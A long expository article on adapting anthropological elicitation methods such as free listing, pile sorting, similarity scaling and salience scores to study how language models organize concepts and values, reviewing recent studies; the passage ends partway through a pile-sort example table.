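# Ethnographic elicitation methods for mapping how language models organize concepts and values

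## What the methods were made for and what they ask of a language model

Ethnographic elicitation methods are short, structured interview tasks that anthropologists use to find out how a group of people divides up some part of its world. An interviewer might ask villagers to name every illness they know, sort cards with those names into piles, or pick the odd one out of three. Combining many people's answers shows which illnesses they recognize, which ones they see as alike, and how far they agree. The methods come from cognitive anthropology, the branch of cultural anthropology that studies what knowledge people share and how they organize it. Researchers now give similar tasks to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, to map how these systems organize concepts and values. The answers are easy to collect, but it is hard to tell whether the patterns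 in them come from the model, the task, or the wording of the prompt. Anthropologists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s.

### Finding categories instead of imposing them

After the Second World War, George Peter Murdock at Yale was comparing hundreds of societies using a coding scheme. Graduate students read the ethnographies and coded each society's marriage system, kinship system, and even the construction of its house walls. Boster describes in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* how the students came to feel that the codes poorly captured how members of those societies understood themselves. Their rebellion was slightly odd because they believed equally firmly that cultures might differ almost without limit and that the right formal methods could recover each culture's own categories intact.

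A disagreement about a Pacific island shows what bothered them. Ward Goodenough and another anthropologist, John Fischer, both took household censuses on Truk, and their classifications of where married couples lived came out significantly different. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, recounts Goodenough's diagnosis. The two men had taken categories designed for comparing societies and applied them to the choices of individual islanders, who choose by criteria that their own culture supplies. On this view a more careful census would not have helped. (Appell thinks Goodenough overdrew the contrast, and Goodenough himself later treated description and comparison as connected.)

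The students modeled their approach on linguistics. Charles Frake, one of the Yale group, explained the reasoning in a 1977 discussion, transcribed by Cole, Dore and colleagues (2015) in *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake*. He said that a linguist cannot force the categories of Latin grammar onto a new language and has to discover the categories that language has. The linguist Kenneth Pike had already named this contrast in 1954, shortening "phonemic" and "phonetic" to "emic" and "etic". Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) explain in *Emic and etic* that phonetics describes the sounds of all languages in one notation, while phonemics works out which differences matter to the speakers of a particular language. The difference between R and L matters in English because it distinguishes "rip" from "lip", but the difference between a Scot's R and a Londoner's doesn't matter.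 An etic description of a culture uses categories the researcher brings, while an emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people in it.

Kin terms were the first test because they looked easy. Componential analysis takes a set of contrasting terms and looks for the features that distinguish them. The encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis* gives Goodenough's 1951 account of kinship on Truk as the first ethnographic use of the technique. In an especially neat case, Harold Conklin showed that the eight pronouns of Hanunóo, a Philippine language, fill every combination of three yes-or-no features: whether the speaker is included, whether the hearer is included, and whether the group is the smallest possible. Frake (1961) extended the approach to illness in *The diagnosis of disease among the Subanun of Mindanao*, analysing the terms the Subanun, a Philippine people, use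 to cope with disease. In *The ethnographic study of cognitive systems*, Frake (1962) argued more generally that investigators who order observations only by preconceived categories obscure the real content of a culture.

The trouble with componential analysis is that more than one set of features can fit the same terms, as in two rival accounts of American English kin terms. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins separated the terms by absolute generation, which put grandfather and grandson at opposite ends. A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade, in 1964, treated those two as alike because each is two generations away from the speaker. To decide between the accounts, Romney and D'Andrade showed 116 high school students all 56 possible sets of three from eight male kin terms and asked them to name the term in each set most different from the other two. The students judged grandfather closer to grandson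 than to father, which favoured Romney and D'Andrade's account. Weller (2024), a former student of Romney's, credits the study in the memoir *A. Kimball Romney* with introducing both the free list (a respondent's own list of the items in a domain) and the judgment of items in threes.

Boster thinks the verdict matters little, because speakers seem to have both ways of arranging the terms available. Given "grandfather, father, grandson", most American English speakers pick "father" as the odd one out. Given "my grandfather, my father, my grandson", most pick "my grandson", as Wallace and Atkins would predict. Adding "my" shifts attention from the relationships to particular people, two older men and a youngster. Neither answer is a mistake, but the wording determines which arrangement a researcher records. Since wording can change how native speakers group words they have used since childhood,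 researchers cannot assume that any prompt to a language model is neutral.

The 1964 study used similarity judgments to test an analysis derived independently of them. Later researchers mostly built their pictures directly from the judgments and dropped the independent test, so doubts remained about whether the pictures were psychologically real. Procedures did improve. Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published a method for measuring agreement in 1986, and in 1988 Weller and Romney collected the wider set of elicitation methods in a field handbook, *Systematic Data Collection*. One of its rules, quoted by Horowitz (2009) in *A review of consensus analysis methods*, is that informants, rather than the investigator, should define the domain in their own language. In practice, investigators collect free lists first and build every later task from the items on them.

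That rule reduces the researcher's influence without removing it. Marvin Harris, the main critic of the emic programme, objected that ethnographers teach their informants how to give properly emic answers, as Mostowlansky and Rota report. Appell adds the logical objection that nobody can describe one system without reference to any other. Even the request "name all the virtues you know" presupposes that "virtue" is a category worth having. Both objections are stronger for a language model, because its entire interview is text that somebody else wrote and it has usually been trained to follow instructions. Agreement among its answers may be only prompt echo, meaning that it comes from words supplied in the question.

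### Three questions about a domain

Horowitz, following Weller and Romney's handbook, defines a cultural domain as a structured collection of terms or statements that all concern one subject and are "on the same level of contrast". Apples and pears are on the same level, while fruit is a level above them. The example domain from here on consists of eight virtues: honesty, fairness, kindness, courage, loyalty, obedience, caution and curiosity. All numbers attached to these virtues are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

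The "conceptual structure" of such a domain can mean which items belong to it, how those items relate to each other, or how much respondents agree on either. Researchers use different methods to study each of these.

| What the researcher wants to know | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which items belong to the domain | Free lists | Does caution turn up at all when respondents list virtues? |
| How the items are related | Pile sorts (grouping items by similarity) and triad tests (judging three at a time) | Does obedience go with loyalty or with caution? |
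| How far respondents share the structure | Consensus analysis | Do respondents agree closely enough about which virtues matter most to have one set of answers in common? |

The items people list and the way they arrange them can vary independently. Two groups might list the same eight virtues but arrange them differently, or agree closely on an arrangement that leaves out curiosity. So a language model that produces a human-looking list may not relate the items as people do.

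These methods belong to anthropology because they study shared knowledge. Kronenfeld, Bennardo and colleagues (2011), in *A Companion to Cognitive Anthropology*, say that cognitive anthropology differs from cognitive psychology in its focus on collective knowledge, though they admit the line can be subtle. The consensus model, a statistical method from 1986, uses agreement among informants to estimate the shared answers, called the answer key, and each informant's competence, which is the probability that the informant knows the shared answer to a question. It is clear enough what an informant is when the subjects are people, but a researcher studying language models has to decide whether the informants are repeated runs of one system, different prompts, different personas or different systems. The meaning of "shared" changes with that choice.

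### A language model as a respondent

A language model receives a prompt, which is simply a stretch of text, and computes a score for every word or word-piece that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the program draws one piece at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous it is. If $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that candidate is

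$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after "One important virtue is" the only candidates are honesty, kindness and courage, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, honesty comes up 67 percent of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 87 percent of the time, and at 2, 51 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of honesty approaches 100 percent.

Temperature matters a good deal for methods that count agreement. Twenty runs near temperature zero amount to one informant copied twenty times. Twenty runs at a high temperature differ, but they are still draws from a single distribution, not answers from twenty people with different upbringings. A researcher can raise or lower agreement by changing the temperature, so a figure for agreement among runs means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

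Training to predict text can affect a model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97 percent of the time when the right answer was 30, but 17 percent of the time when it was 29, probably because "30" is more common in written text. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well not have this weakness, but a similar problem could affect elicitation. A model may list a virtue early because its name is a common word, regardless of how the virtue ranks among the others.

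Most systems in public use have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to carry out requests as an assistant, and often through further training on human ratings of their answers. Ku and colleagues compare the effect of this later training to demand characteristics, psychologists' term for participants' tendency to give the answer they think the experimenter wants or society approves of. As evidence, they cite a test in which GPT-4 chose between "Julia" and "Ben" for a series of words. It often linked Julia with home, parent and wedding, and Ben with office, management and salary. But when asked whether women are poor at management, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping.

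Ku and colleagues interpret the associations as closer to what the system represents internally. That may be right, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it. Having to match six words to two names tends to prompt a stereotype, just as a blunt question about women prompts a disclaimer. The experiment does establish that the same system gave conflicting answers on two tasks about the same subject.

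Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, defined the emic and etic approaches by their operations. In emic work, an ethnographer and an informant discuss a domain so that the ethnographer can learn how it is organized in the informant's mind. Etic work looks for patterns outside the mind and does not require conversation. Harris's pairing of "inside" with "by conversation" no longer holds for language models, because anyone with access to a model's internals can examine its hidden states without asking it a question. Hidden states are the lists of numbers by which the model represents a piece of text at each of its layers, and researchers can study them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those states. For many of the leading systems, though, outsiders lack this access and can study only behaviour.

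Harris had another reason to distrust conversation. Farmers he studied in southern India told him that they fed male and female calves alike, yet the male calves were much more likely to die. According to Mostowlansky and Rota's summary of his explanation, the farmers had no use for male draught animals but a religious rule forbade slaughter, so they let male calves starve and attributed the deaths to weakness. Listing and sorting virtues could likewise produce an account of what matters that has little to do with conduct.

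### Similarity matrices, maps and trees

Pile sorts, triad tests and plain ratings all produce a similarity matrix, a table giving the similarity of every pair of items. Eight virtues make 28 pairs, but four virtues are enough to show the method. Similarity here is scored from 0 (nothing in common) to 10 (identical).

| | Honesty | Fairness | Obedience | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | – | 7 | 6 | 5 |
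| **Fairness** | 7 | – | 5 | 6 |
| **Obedience** | 6 | 5 | – | 7 |
| **Caution** | 5 | 6 | 7 | – |

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. Subtracting each similarity from 10 gives distances of 3, 4 and 5, and the procedure finds positions that place the points that far apart. The four points here fit exactly at the corners of a rectangle measuring 3 by 4 units, with diagonals of 5. Honesty and fairness are at the ends of one short side, and obedience and caution are at the ends of the other. Real judgments never fit this well, so the program finds the positions with the least misfit. The non-metric version, which dates from the 1960s, aims only to preserve the order of the distances. Weller considers this an advantage over the older factor analysis, because it assumes less about the data and usually needs fewer dimensions.

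The map comes without labels. A researcher may name the long side of the rectangle "fair dealing versus playing safe", but doing so reintroduces an etic category. Drawing a map at all is also open to an objection from Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break the rules that distances obey. For example, people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, while the distance between two points is the same in both directions. To find out whether a language model does this, a researcher has to prompt it with each pair in both orders.

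Hierarchical clustering draws a tree from the same table. It starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. In this table, honesty joins fairness and obedience joins caution, both at a distance of 3. The two pairs then join at 4.5, the average of the four distances between their members. The procedure produces a tree from any table, even one filled with random numbers, so the existence of clusters is not evidence of categories.

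These tools work on language models without modification. Ku and colleagues report that scaling similarity judgments from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had learned largely from text, recovered the colour wheel. It also recovered the helix that describes how people hear musical pitch, where tones an octave apart sound more alike than their distance on the keyboard would suggest. These results are good evidence that the models' answers carry a human-like structure, but they don't show whether that structure predicts behaviour on other tasks. Research on people sets a useful standard for testing this. According to Weller, distances on people's maps also predicted how they solved analogies, how fast they made judgments, and which words they recalled together.

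### Comparing two structures

Suppose a second wording of the prompt gives a slightly different table. Honesty–obedience and fairness–caution are now at 7, honesty–fairness and obedience–caution at 6, and the other two pairs stay at 5. How similar are the two structures?

One way to find out is to correlate the matching entries, which neuroscientists and AI researchers call representational similarity analysis. This doesn't require a map, and the overall level of the ratings doesn't affect the result, so a respondent who uses only the top of the scale can still match one who uses only the bottom. For the six pairs here, the correlation is 0.5.

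The other way is to compare the maps with a Procrustes fit, which shifts, turns, flips and resizes one map until it lies as closely as possible over the other, then measures the remaining gaps. Here each virtue ends up 0.7 units from its counterpart, on a map 5 units from corner to corner, and the squared gaps come to about 8 percent of the map's total squared spread. By that measure the two structures are nearly the same. Yet the trees are completely different, because honesty now pairs with obedience and fairness with caution.

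All three results are correct. Both maps are nearly square rectangles with the virtues in the same order around the edge, and the Procrustes fit reflects that. The tree depends on which side of the rectangle is shorter, so a one-point change on the scale is enough to rearrange it. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can make a language model look stable or erratic even when its arithmetic is correct.

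Small domains also make it harder to tell whether two matrices match by more than chance. Each item appears in several pairs, so the entries of a matrix aren't independent and the usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. Researchers instead shuffle the item labels many times and count how often the shuffled matrices match as well as the real ones. Four items allow only 24 arrangements, which is too few to show much, while eight allow 40,320. It also helps to compare two batches of runs from the same prompt before comparing different prompts. A correlation of 0.5 between two wordings is a sign of trouble if batches from the same wording correlate at 0.95, but unremarkable if they correlate at 0.55.

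## Free listing: which items belong to a domain and which come first

To collect a free list, an interviewer makes a single request, such as "name all the virtues you can think of", and records the answers in order without offering examples. Anthropologists have collected free lists of wildflowers, plants that treat intestinal worms, things gods dislike, and what makes a person good or bad. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, recommend the method because it doesn't force responses and because people who struggle with rating scales find it easy.

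The order of a list carries information too. Items that individuals name early also tend to appear on more people's lists, a pattern that Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane trace to Romney and D'Andrade's 1964 study of kin terms. This is the main reason for treating position and frequency as signs of the same thing, salience. Salience may mean how easily an item comes to mind or how much it matters to the respondent. A list doesn't separate the two, which is a bigger problem when the domain is virtues than when it is wildflowers.

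### Smith's S

The usual measure of salience is Smith's S. In a list of $L$ items, the item at rank $R$ scores $(L - R + 1)/L$, so the first item scores 1 and the last scores $1/L$. An item missing from the list scores 0. S is the average of these scores over all $N$ lists:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{L_j - R_j + 1}{L_j} \text{ if list } j \text{ contains the item, otherwise } 0$$

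Suppose three respondents list virtues as follows.

| Respondent | List, in the order given |
|---|---|
| A | honesty, kindness, courage, loyalty |
| B | fairness, honesty, kindness, courage, curiosity |
| C | loyalty, fairness, kindness, obedience |

Honesty is first of four items on one list, second of five on another and absent from the last, so its S is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.60. Kindness scores 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.62. It ranks slightly higher than honesty because it appears on all three lists, although never first. Caution appears on none of them, so it scores 0.

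Since S combines frequency and position, it helps to report the two separately as well. In Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's practice data, which are invented lists of fruit from 20 respondents, peach is nearer the top, on average, of the lists that include it than apple is. But only two respondents named peach and 15 named apple, so peach's S is 0.09 and apple's is 0.57.

Before calculating these scores, researchers have to decide which answers count as the same item. If "truthfulness" counts as honesty, a respondent who listed both has listed honesty twice, and adding both scores would let that person count as more than one respondent. A common remedy is to keep only the earliest mention. Matching answers takes an afternoon of clerical work in a village study, but with thousands of machine-made lists it becomes one of the main places where a result can go wrong.

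### How many lists are enough

The formula doesn't determine how many lists to collect, but it does limit the sampling error in S. Each list contributes a score between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the scores is at most about 0.5, and the 95 percent margin of error is at most about $0.98/\sqrt{N}$. That is ±0.22 with 20 lists and ±0.10 with 100. A gap like the one between kindness and honesty above is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference.

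The real margin is usually smaller than this worst case, and Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, show how to estimate it with methods that include the bootstrap. The researcher draws lists at random from the sample, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original, then computes S and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty interval. The same procedure works for the difference between two items or two groups. They criticize most free-list research for comparing scores informally without estimating their uncertainty.

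Finding the limits of a domain takes far more lists than finding its most common items, because new respondents keep adding rare items long after the common ones have settled. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) analysed data in which 106 people each had a minute to say words beginning with F. They produced 476 different words, of which 201 were each said by only one person. Words beginning with F are not a cultural domain, and a set like the virtues is presumably smaller, but such tasks typically produce a few items that many people name and a long tail of items that few people name.

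The top of a free list does seem to be stable. In *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure of Cultural Domains*, Wagner compared five sets of free lists about music, which differed to varying degrees in language, time, place and participants. The most important terms recurred in all five. Samples from more similar circumstances also had more similar term frequencies, as one would hope from a method meant to detect shared culture.

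### When a language model writes the list

People stop listing when they run out of ideas or when the interviewer ends the task. A language model seldom stops for either reason, so the request has to set the length. The number of illnesses a villager can name is a measure of what the villager knows, but a list whose length was set in advance doesn't provide that evidence. A request for 25 virtues will usually get 25, and the later ones may be items the model would never have listed without a set number.

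The requested length also changes Smith's S directly. If a language model always names courage fourth, courage scores 0.4 on each list when the prompt requests five virtues and 0.88 when it requests 25. Researchers should therefore cut all the lists to the same length before comparing scores from prompts that request different lengths.

Language models also don't always list the number of words requested. Qiu and colleagues tested 34 models in 45 configurations on the F task. Each prompt described one of the 106 human participants by age and education and gave the number of words that person had produced, 17 on average. In 33 configurations the model came close to that number. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo missed it by an average of 57 words, and Claude 4.6 Opus, a much newer model, missed it by about four.

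The more serious change is that repeated samples replace people. Qiu and colleagues varied the prompts between simulated participants, but the lists were still far more alike than the human ones. People produced 476 different words. Of the 21 model configurations they kept for this analysis, the most varied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226, and the least varied produced 62. More reasoning had no consistent effect. Turning on extended thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count to 137, while raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort increased its count from 139 to 158. Drawing each simulated participant's list from a randomly chosen model didn't restore human variety either, probably because the models share so much vocabulary.

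This affects the uncertainty interval as well. A thousand runs of one prompt will give S a very narrow interval, but the interval covers only the luck of sampling from one system under one wording. To learn how far S depends on the wording, a researcher has to write several versions of the prompt and resample those too. (Whether runs deserve to count as informants at all is a problem that consensus analysis makes acute.)

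Qiu and colleagues' data are also relevant to the suspicion that language models list common words first. The correlation between a word's frequency in English and the number of people who named it was 0.55. The corresponding correlation was 0.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most human-like system, and 0.03 for GPT-4o. Word frequency therefore affects human lists about as much as Claude's, so its influence is not peculiar to models. However, the task was defined by spelling, which leaves meaning little influence on which words are listed, and frequency could have a quite different effect on a list of virtues.

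### CHOIR: free lists from nine language models

Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, applied the anthropologists' procedure with few changes to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The basic prompt requested the "top 25 responses" to a question and allowed "N/A" for any places the model couldn't fill, which restores some of the freedom to stop when items run out. A second version also invited the model to go beyond its first instincts. With two versions, up to three temperatures and five runs of each combination, one model could produce up to 30 lists per question.

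CHOIR instructed the language models to rank their answers from the one held with most confidence or depth to the one held with least. Fieldworkers don't ask for a ranking, and the order in which a respondent lists items is evidence because the respondent didn't plan it. CHOIR's salience scores are therefore closer to declared priorities than scores from fieldwork are.

Wigler and Tsfasman reduced the lists to shared items so they could compare them. They used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to turn each numbered entry into one concept. An OpenAI embedding model then placed similar concepts close together in a space, and a clustering program grouped nearby concepts into a codebook for each question. Finally, they used Smith's S to rank the grouped concepts for each language model.

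The agreement between two such rankings is their rank-biased overlap. It takes the share of items that two lists have in common in their first place, then in their first two places, then in their first three, and averages these shares with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the proportion of items the two lists share down to depth $d$, and Wigler and Tsfasman set $p$ at 0.9. If one list begins honesty, kindness, fairness and another begins kindness, honesty, courage, then $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are 0, 1 and 2/3. Agreement near the top counts most, but swapping two adjacent items lowers the score only slightly.

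Some overlap would occur by chance, so Wigler and Tsfasman randomly reassigned the concepts among the language models 1,000 times and divided the actual overlap by the average overlap after reassignment. A ratio above 1 means more overlap than expected by chance.

Wigler and Tsfasman applied this to 100 open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used in 2025 to show how similar different language models' answers are. Overlap was above chance on 93 of the 100 prompts, but it was low. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.24 (6.5 times chance) for the prompts they class as narrowest, such as requests for a paraphrase, and 0.03 (1.1 times chance) for the widest, such as "Name one meaning of life." This difference is partly due to how they define width, since their width score goes down as overlap goes up. Still, the low overlap on broad questions suggests that language models whose first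 answers look alike can differ a good deal over a list of 25 items.

Many of these prompts don't define a cultural domain. For example, no one treats twenty-five ways to rephrase "I didn't enjoy it" as belonging together. The results are therefore better evidence of how similarly language models respond to requests than of how they divide up a subject.

Wigler and Tsfasman also tested whether a set of lists can be traced to the model and persona that produced it. They added persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a described person. The prompts were based on five invented personalities, each with a profile of 10,000 to 30,000 characters. A simple classifier matched each set of lists to the model or persona with the closest average list profile. It identified the model 87.7 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing among the nine models. It identified the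 persona 10.1 percent of the time.

The persona figure is below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five, because differences between language models dominate the comparison and mislead the classifier about the persona. Shuffling the persona labels within each language model lowered accuracy to 2.4 percent, so the original labels did carry some signal. When Wigler and Tsfasman ran the test separately for each language model, accuracy rose to 32.3 percent. A persona description several pages long evidently changes which items come up, but much less than switching to another company's system does. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to turn one language model into a varied population of respondents.

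### Prompt echo

If a prompt asks a model to "list virtues, such as honesty and fairness", those two words will probably appear near the top of every list, an effect called prompt echo. CHOIR measures prompt echo as the proportion of listed concepts whose embeddings are very close to that of some term in the question.

Wigler and Tsfasman compared two prompts about language models' own workings. In the first, they told the models that human inner life includes noticing, interest, effort, uncertainty, recognition, surprise and understanding, and asked for up to 25 processes with similar functions. In the second, they left out these cue words and asked for up to 25 processes or states that might be analogous to inner experience. The share of listed concepts that echoed the prompt was 78.3 percent with the cue words and 4.4 percent without them. The ratio of agreement to chance rose from 1.10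 to 2.27 when the cue words were removed.

Agreement above chance rose when the shared cue was removed, probably because when every language model repeats the same seven words, randomly shuffled lists also overlap heavily and the ratio stays close to 1. With the open prompt, the models agreed on concepts that the question hadn't supplied, though these may still come from similar training data rather than from anything the models can observe about themselves. The longer prompt also told the models to avoid psychological vocabulary, so the cue words weren't the only difference between the two prompts.

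In a follow-up with six of the general prompts, removing cue words reduced echo for all six, but the overlap between language models fell for three and rose for three. So a researcher can't correct for echo by subtracting a fixed amount from the agreement, and has to run the prompt both with and without its cues.

A prompt's wording affects lists even when it supplies no vocabulary. On 65 of the 100 questions, the invitation to push beyond first instincts produced lists in which more than half the concepts were absent from the basic prompt's lists. Sampling variation may explain part of this difference, but a researcher who treats the first list as the whole domain is likely to miss many concepts.

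Across the nine language models, personas were easier to identify in models whose lists more closely resembled the text of the persona profiles (a correlation of 0.80). Under the strictest rule for removing concepts close to the profiles, which discarded over a third of all concepts, within-model accuracy fell from 32.3 to 28.4 percent. Repetition of the profile therefore explains only part of the persona effect.

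All these figures depend on the coding. Two language models that list "honesty" and "telling the truth" count as agreeing only if the clustering program puts both phrases in one group. What counts as an echo depends on the same embedding. The embedding could also inflate the 87.7 percent, because entries in CHOIR may be full sentences, and a system with distinctive phrasing might land in its own clusters while expressing the same ideas as the others. The coder and one of the respondents are also both Claude models. None of this shows that the coding is bad, but it needs checking against human coders.

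The human check in CHOIR tested a separate module, in which language models pick out rare but recurring answers worth a closer look. Twenty-five people each chose among such answers for 12 questions. They picked answers from the persona lists about as often as chance would predict (129 times out of 300, against an expected 133). Their choices matched the top choice of the persona-prompted judges 37 percent of the time, and that of the judges without personas 28 percent of the time. These results modestly support the ranking module but don't show whether people would group the answers as the embedding did.

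### Whether language models search memory as people do

Psychologists have long used a similar method, the semantic fluency task, in which people name as many animals as they can in one to three minutes. According to Wagner, free listing is for learning a domain's vocabulary and structure, while fluency tasks are for studying memory and its disorders. Fluency researchers pay attention to the order in which people name items. People typically name animals in groups, such as pets, then sea creatures, then farm animals, and they pause longer between groups than within them.

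Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) compared the way people list items in clusters to an animal foraging among berry bushes, which eats from one bush until the berries get scarce, then moves to another. On this account, people switch between clusters strategically. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, argued that no strategy is necessary. A program that moved at random along the links of a word network, built from human associations, produced similar patterns. Clusters and switches in a list, whether from a person or a language model, therefore don't reveal the process that produced them.

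Language models' lists also contain both clusters of related items and switches between clusters. In *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024) found that a language model generating lists by itself needed an added cue before it would switch. In later studies, models switched when simply asked for a list. In *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) compared 681 human lists of animals with 2,285 from four Llama 3 models. They started each machine list with the first animal from a human one and cut lists to 35 items. They then tabulated how often one kind of animal followed another, and the human and machine tables correlated at 0.70. But people changed category more often, at 55 percent of steps compared with 40 percent for the models.

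Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, reached a similar result without using categories. They measured distances between successive states of each list in an embedding space, for 82 people and for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To keep the lists comparable, they asked the models for lists with lengths drawn from the human ones. People took larger, less predictable steps and covered a wider area than the models. Raising the temperature didn't steadily close the gap. Some settings matched people on one measure or another, but none did on all three, and GPT-4o's range was narrower than people's at every setting. These differences remained even though the researchers gave the models personas from 30 occupations to make their lists more varied.

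Another group of studies ignores the order of the lists and builds networks from them. Two items are strongly linked if respondents who name one also tend to name the other. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, did this for 81 students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o, using lists of animals and of fruit and vegetables along with some free associations. The average path between two words was 4.4 links in ChatGPT-4o's network and about 3.4 in the students'. ChatGPT-4o's network also split into more communities. Domanti and colleagues describe it as more rigid and cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues with results in the same direction.

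That description seems too strong. A link between lion and tiger in people's lists reflects differences in what individuals know and think of, whereas the same link across 81 chats with one system reflects which random draws happened to occur together. The network may therefore describe the variation between samples better than it describes any store of knowledge. This could also explain why network studies find the machine's concepts more spread out while Paris-Colombo and colleagues find its lists more tightly bunched, since the two methods measure different things. Domanti and colleagues' comparison is also uneven because both sides received a one-minute limit that only the students had to keep to.

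The best evidence about how language models search for items comes from their internal activations. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five small open models name animals. In four of them, they used a tool that estimates which words the model is likely to produce from a hidden state partway through the network. They took the 25 strongest candidates at each step and counted those that belonged to the current category and hadn't yet been named. As that count fell, the model became more likely to switch to another category. In three of the four models, the count predicted switches better than the total number of animals left in the category. Switching was thus tied more closely to the animals currently active in the model, much as the foraging account predicts.

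Leckie and colleagues then found a direction in the hidden states that distinguished moments before a switch from other moments, and pushed the states along it while the language model was writing. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, this raised the switch rate from 29 to 70 percent, and pushing the opposite way lowered it to 7 percent. They used random pushes of the same size as a control. The effect was weaker in some other models, but it makes it hard to dismiss the clusters as an accident of how the output looks.

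This doesn't settle whether language models forage strategically. When few sea creatures remain among the likely next words, a model will more often sample another kind of animal, without any decision to switch. Abbott and colleagues make a similar point about people. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance to human search is deep or superficial, and whether it holds in much larger systems than those they studied.

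Most of this work, including the studies by Lacosse and colleagues and Leckie and colleagues, identifies clusters using fixed lists of animal categories drawn up by researchers. Early cognitive anthropologists objected to this very practice. Different category lists also give different switch rates, so Gemma's 29 percent and Llama's 40 percent are not comparable. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* instead fed each person's list to a language model and derived groups from the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly it drew on each earlier word when processing a later one. People's pauses stood out by up to 30 percent more at the boundaries of these groups than at the boundaries of a standard scheme. For human lists, at least, categories fitted to the individual list seem to work better.

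Smith's S does not account for the effect of clustering on salience. Related items tend to be listed together, so an item's rank depends partly on the groups that come before it. If a list of virtues opens with honesty, sincerity and truthfulness, courage can come no higher than fourth, however readily it would have come up alone. The problem is worse with language models because they stay in a group for longer. At the switch rates that Lacosse and colleagues found, the first ten items contain about six runs of related animals in a human list and between four and five in a Llama list. A short list is therefore more likely to miss whole regions of the domain when a language model writes it. No comparable figures exist for virtues, and animals may be an unusually easy case because their kinds are familiar and fairly distinct.

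## Pile sorts: similarity read from groupings

Pile sorts show directly which items a respondent treats as alike, whereas clusters in a free list are only indirect evidence. The researcher writes each item on a card, shuffles the cards, and asks respondents to put similar ones in the same pile. In a free pile sort, respondents can make as many piles as they like, of any size. Burton's *Dissimilarity Measures For Unconstrained Sorting Data* (1975) cites earlier sorting studies of English nouns (1969) and occupations (1972), although UXmatters' *Revisiting the Pile Sort Method of User Research* (2014) dates the method's arrival in anthropology to Michael Burton's work in 1975.

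A constrained sort adds rules, such as a fixed number of piles. In *Mapping Methods*, a study of research priorities, participants could make any number of piles but could not leave a statement in a pile by itself. *Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) gave language models word puzzles in which every group must contain exactly four words. These puzzles have a right answer, so they test whether a model can find the puzzle-maker's categories, not which categories it would form without a set answer.

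In a successive sort, respondents repeatedly divide the cards into smaller piles. *Hierarchical Card Sorting (HCS)* (Monitoring and Evaluation NEWS, 2021) describes a version that starts with all the cards in one pile, and the interviewer asks about the differences between them. Each difference becomes a split, so each respondent produces a tree instead of a single set of piles.

Software designers use the same task, which they call card sorting, to plan menus and websites. In an open sort, participants make up their own categories. In a closed sort, they place cards in categories the researcher supplies, and a hybrid sort lets them do both. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used something close to a closed sort when it had language models pick the category for ten examples that Italian speakers had named. A closed sort can show whether respondents understand someone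 else's categories, but finding out which categories they would make themselves requires an open sort.

### From piles to clusters

Suppose three people sort the eight virtues.

| Sorter | Piles |
|---|---|
| Ana | honesty, fairness, kindness / loyalty, obedience, caution / courage, curiosity |
| Boris | honesty, fairness / kindness / loyalty, obedience / caution / courage, curiosity |
| Carla | honesty, fairness, kindness, loyalty, obedience / caution, courage, curiosity |

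To make a similarity matrix, the researcher counts how many sorters put each pair in the same pile.

| | Hon. | Fair. | Kind. | Loy. | Obed. | Caut. | Cour. | Curi. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
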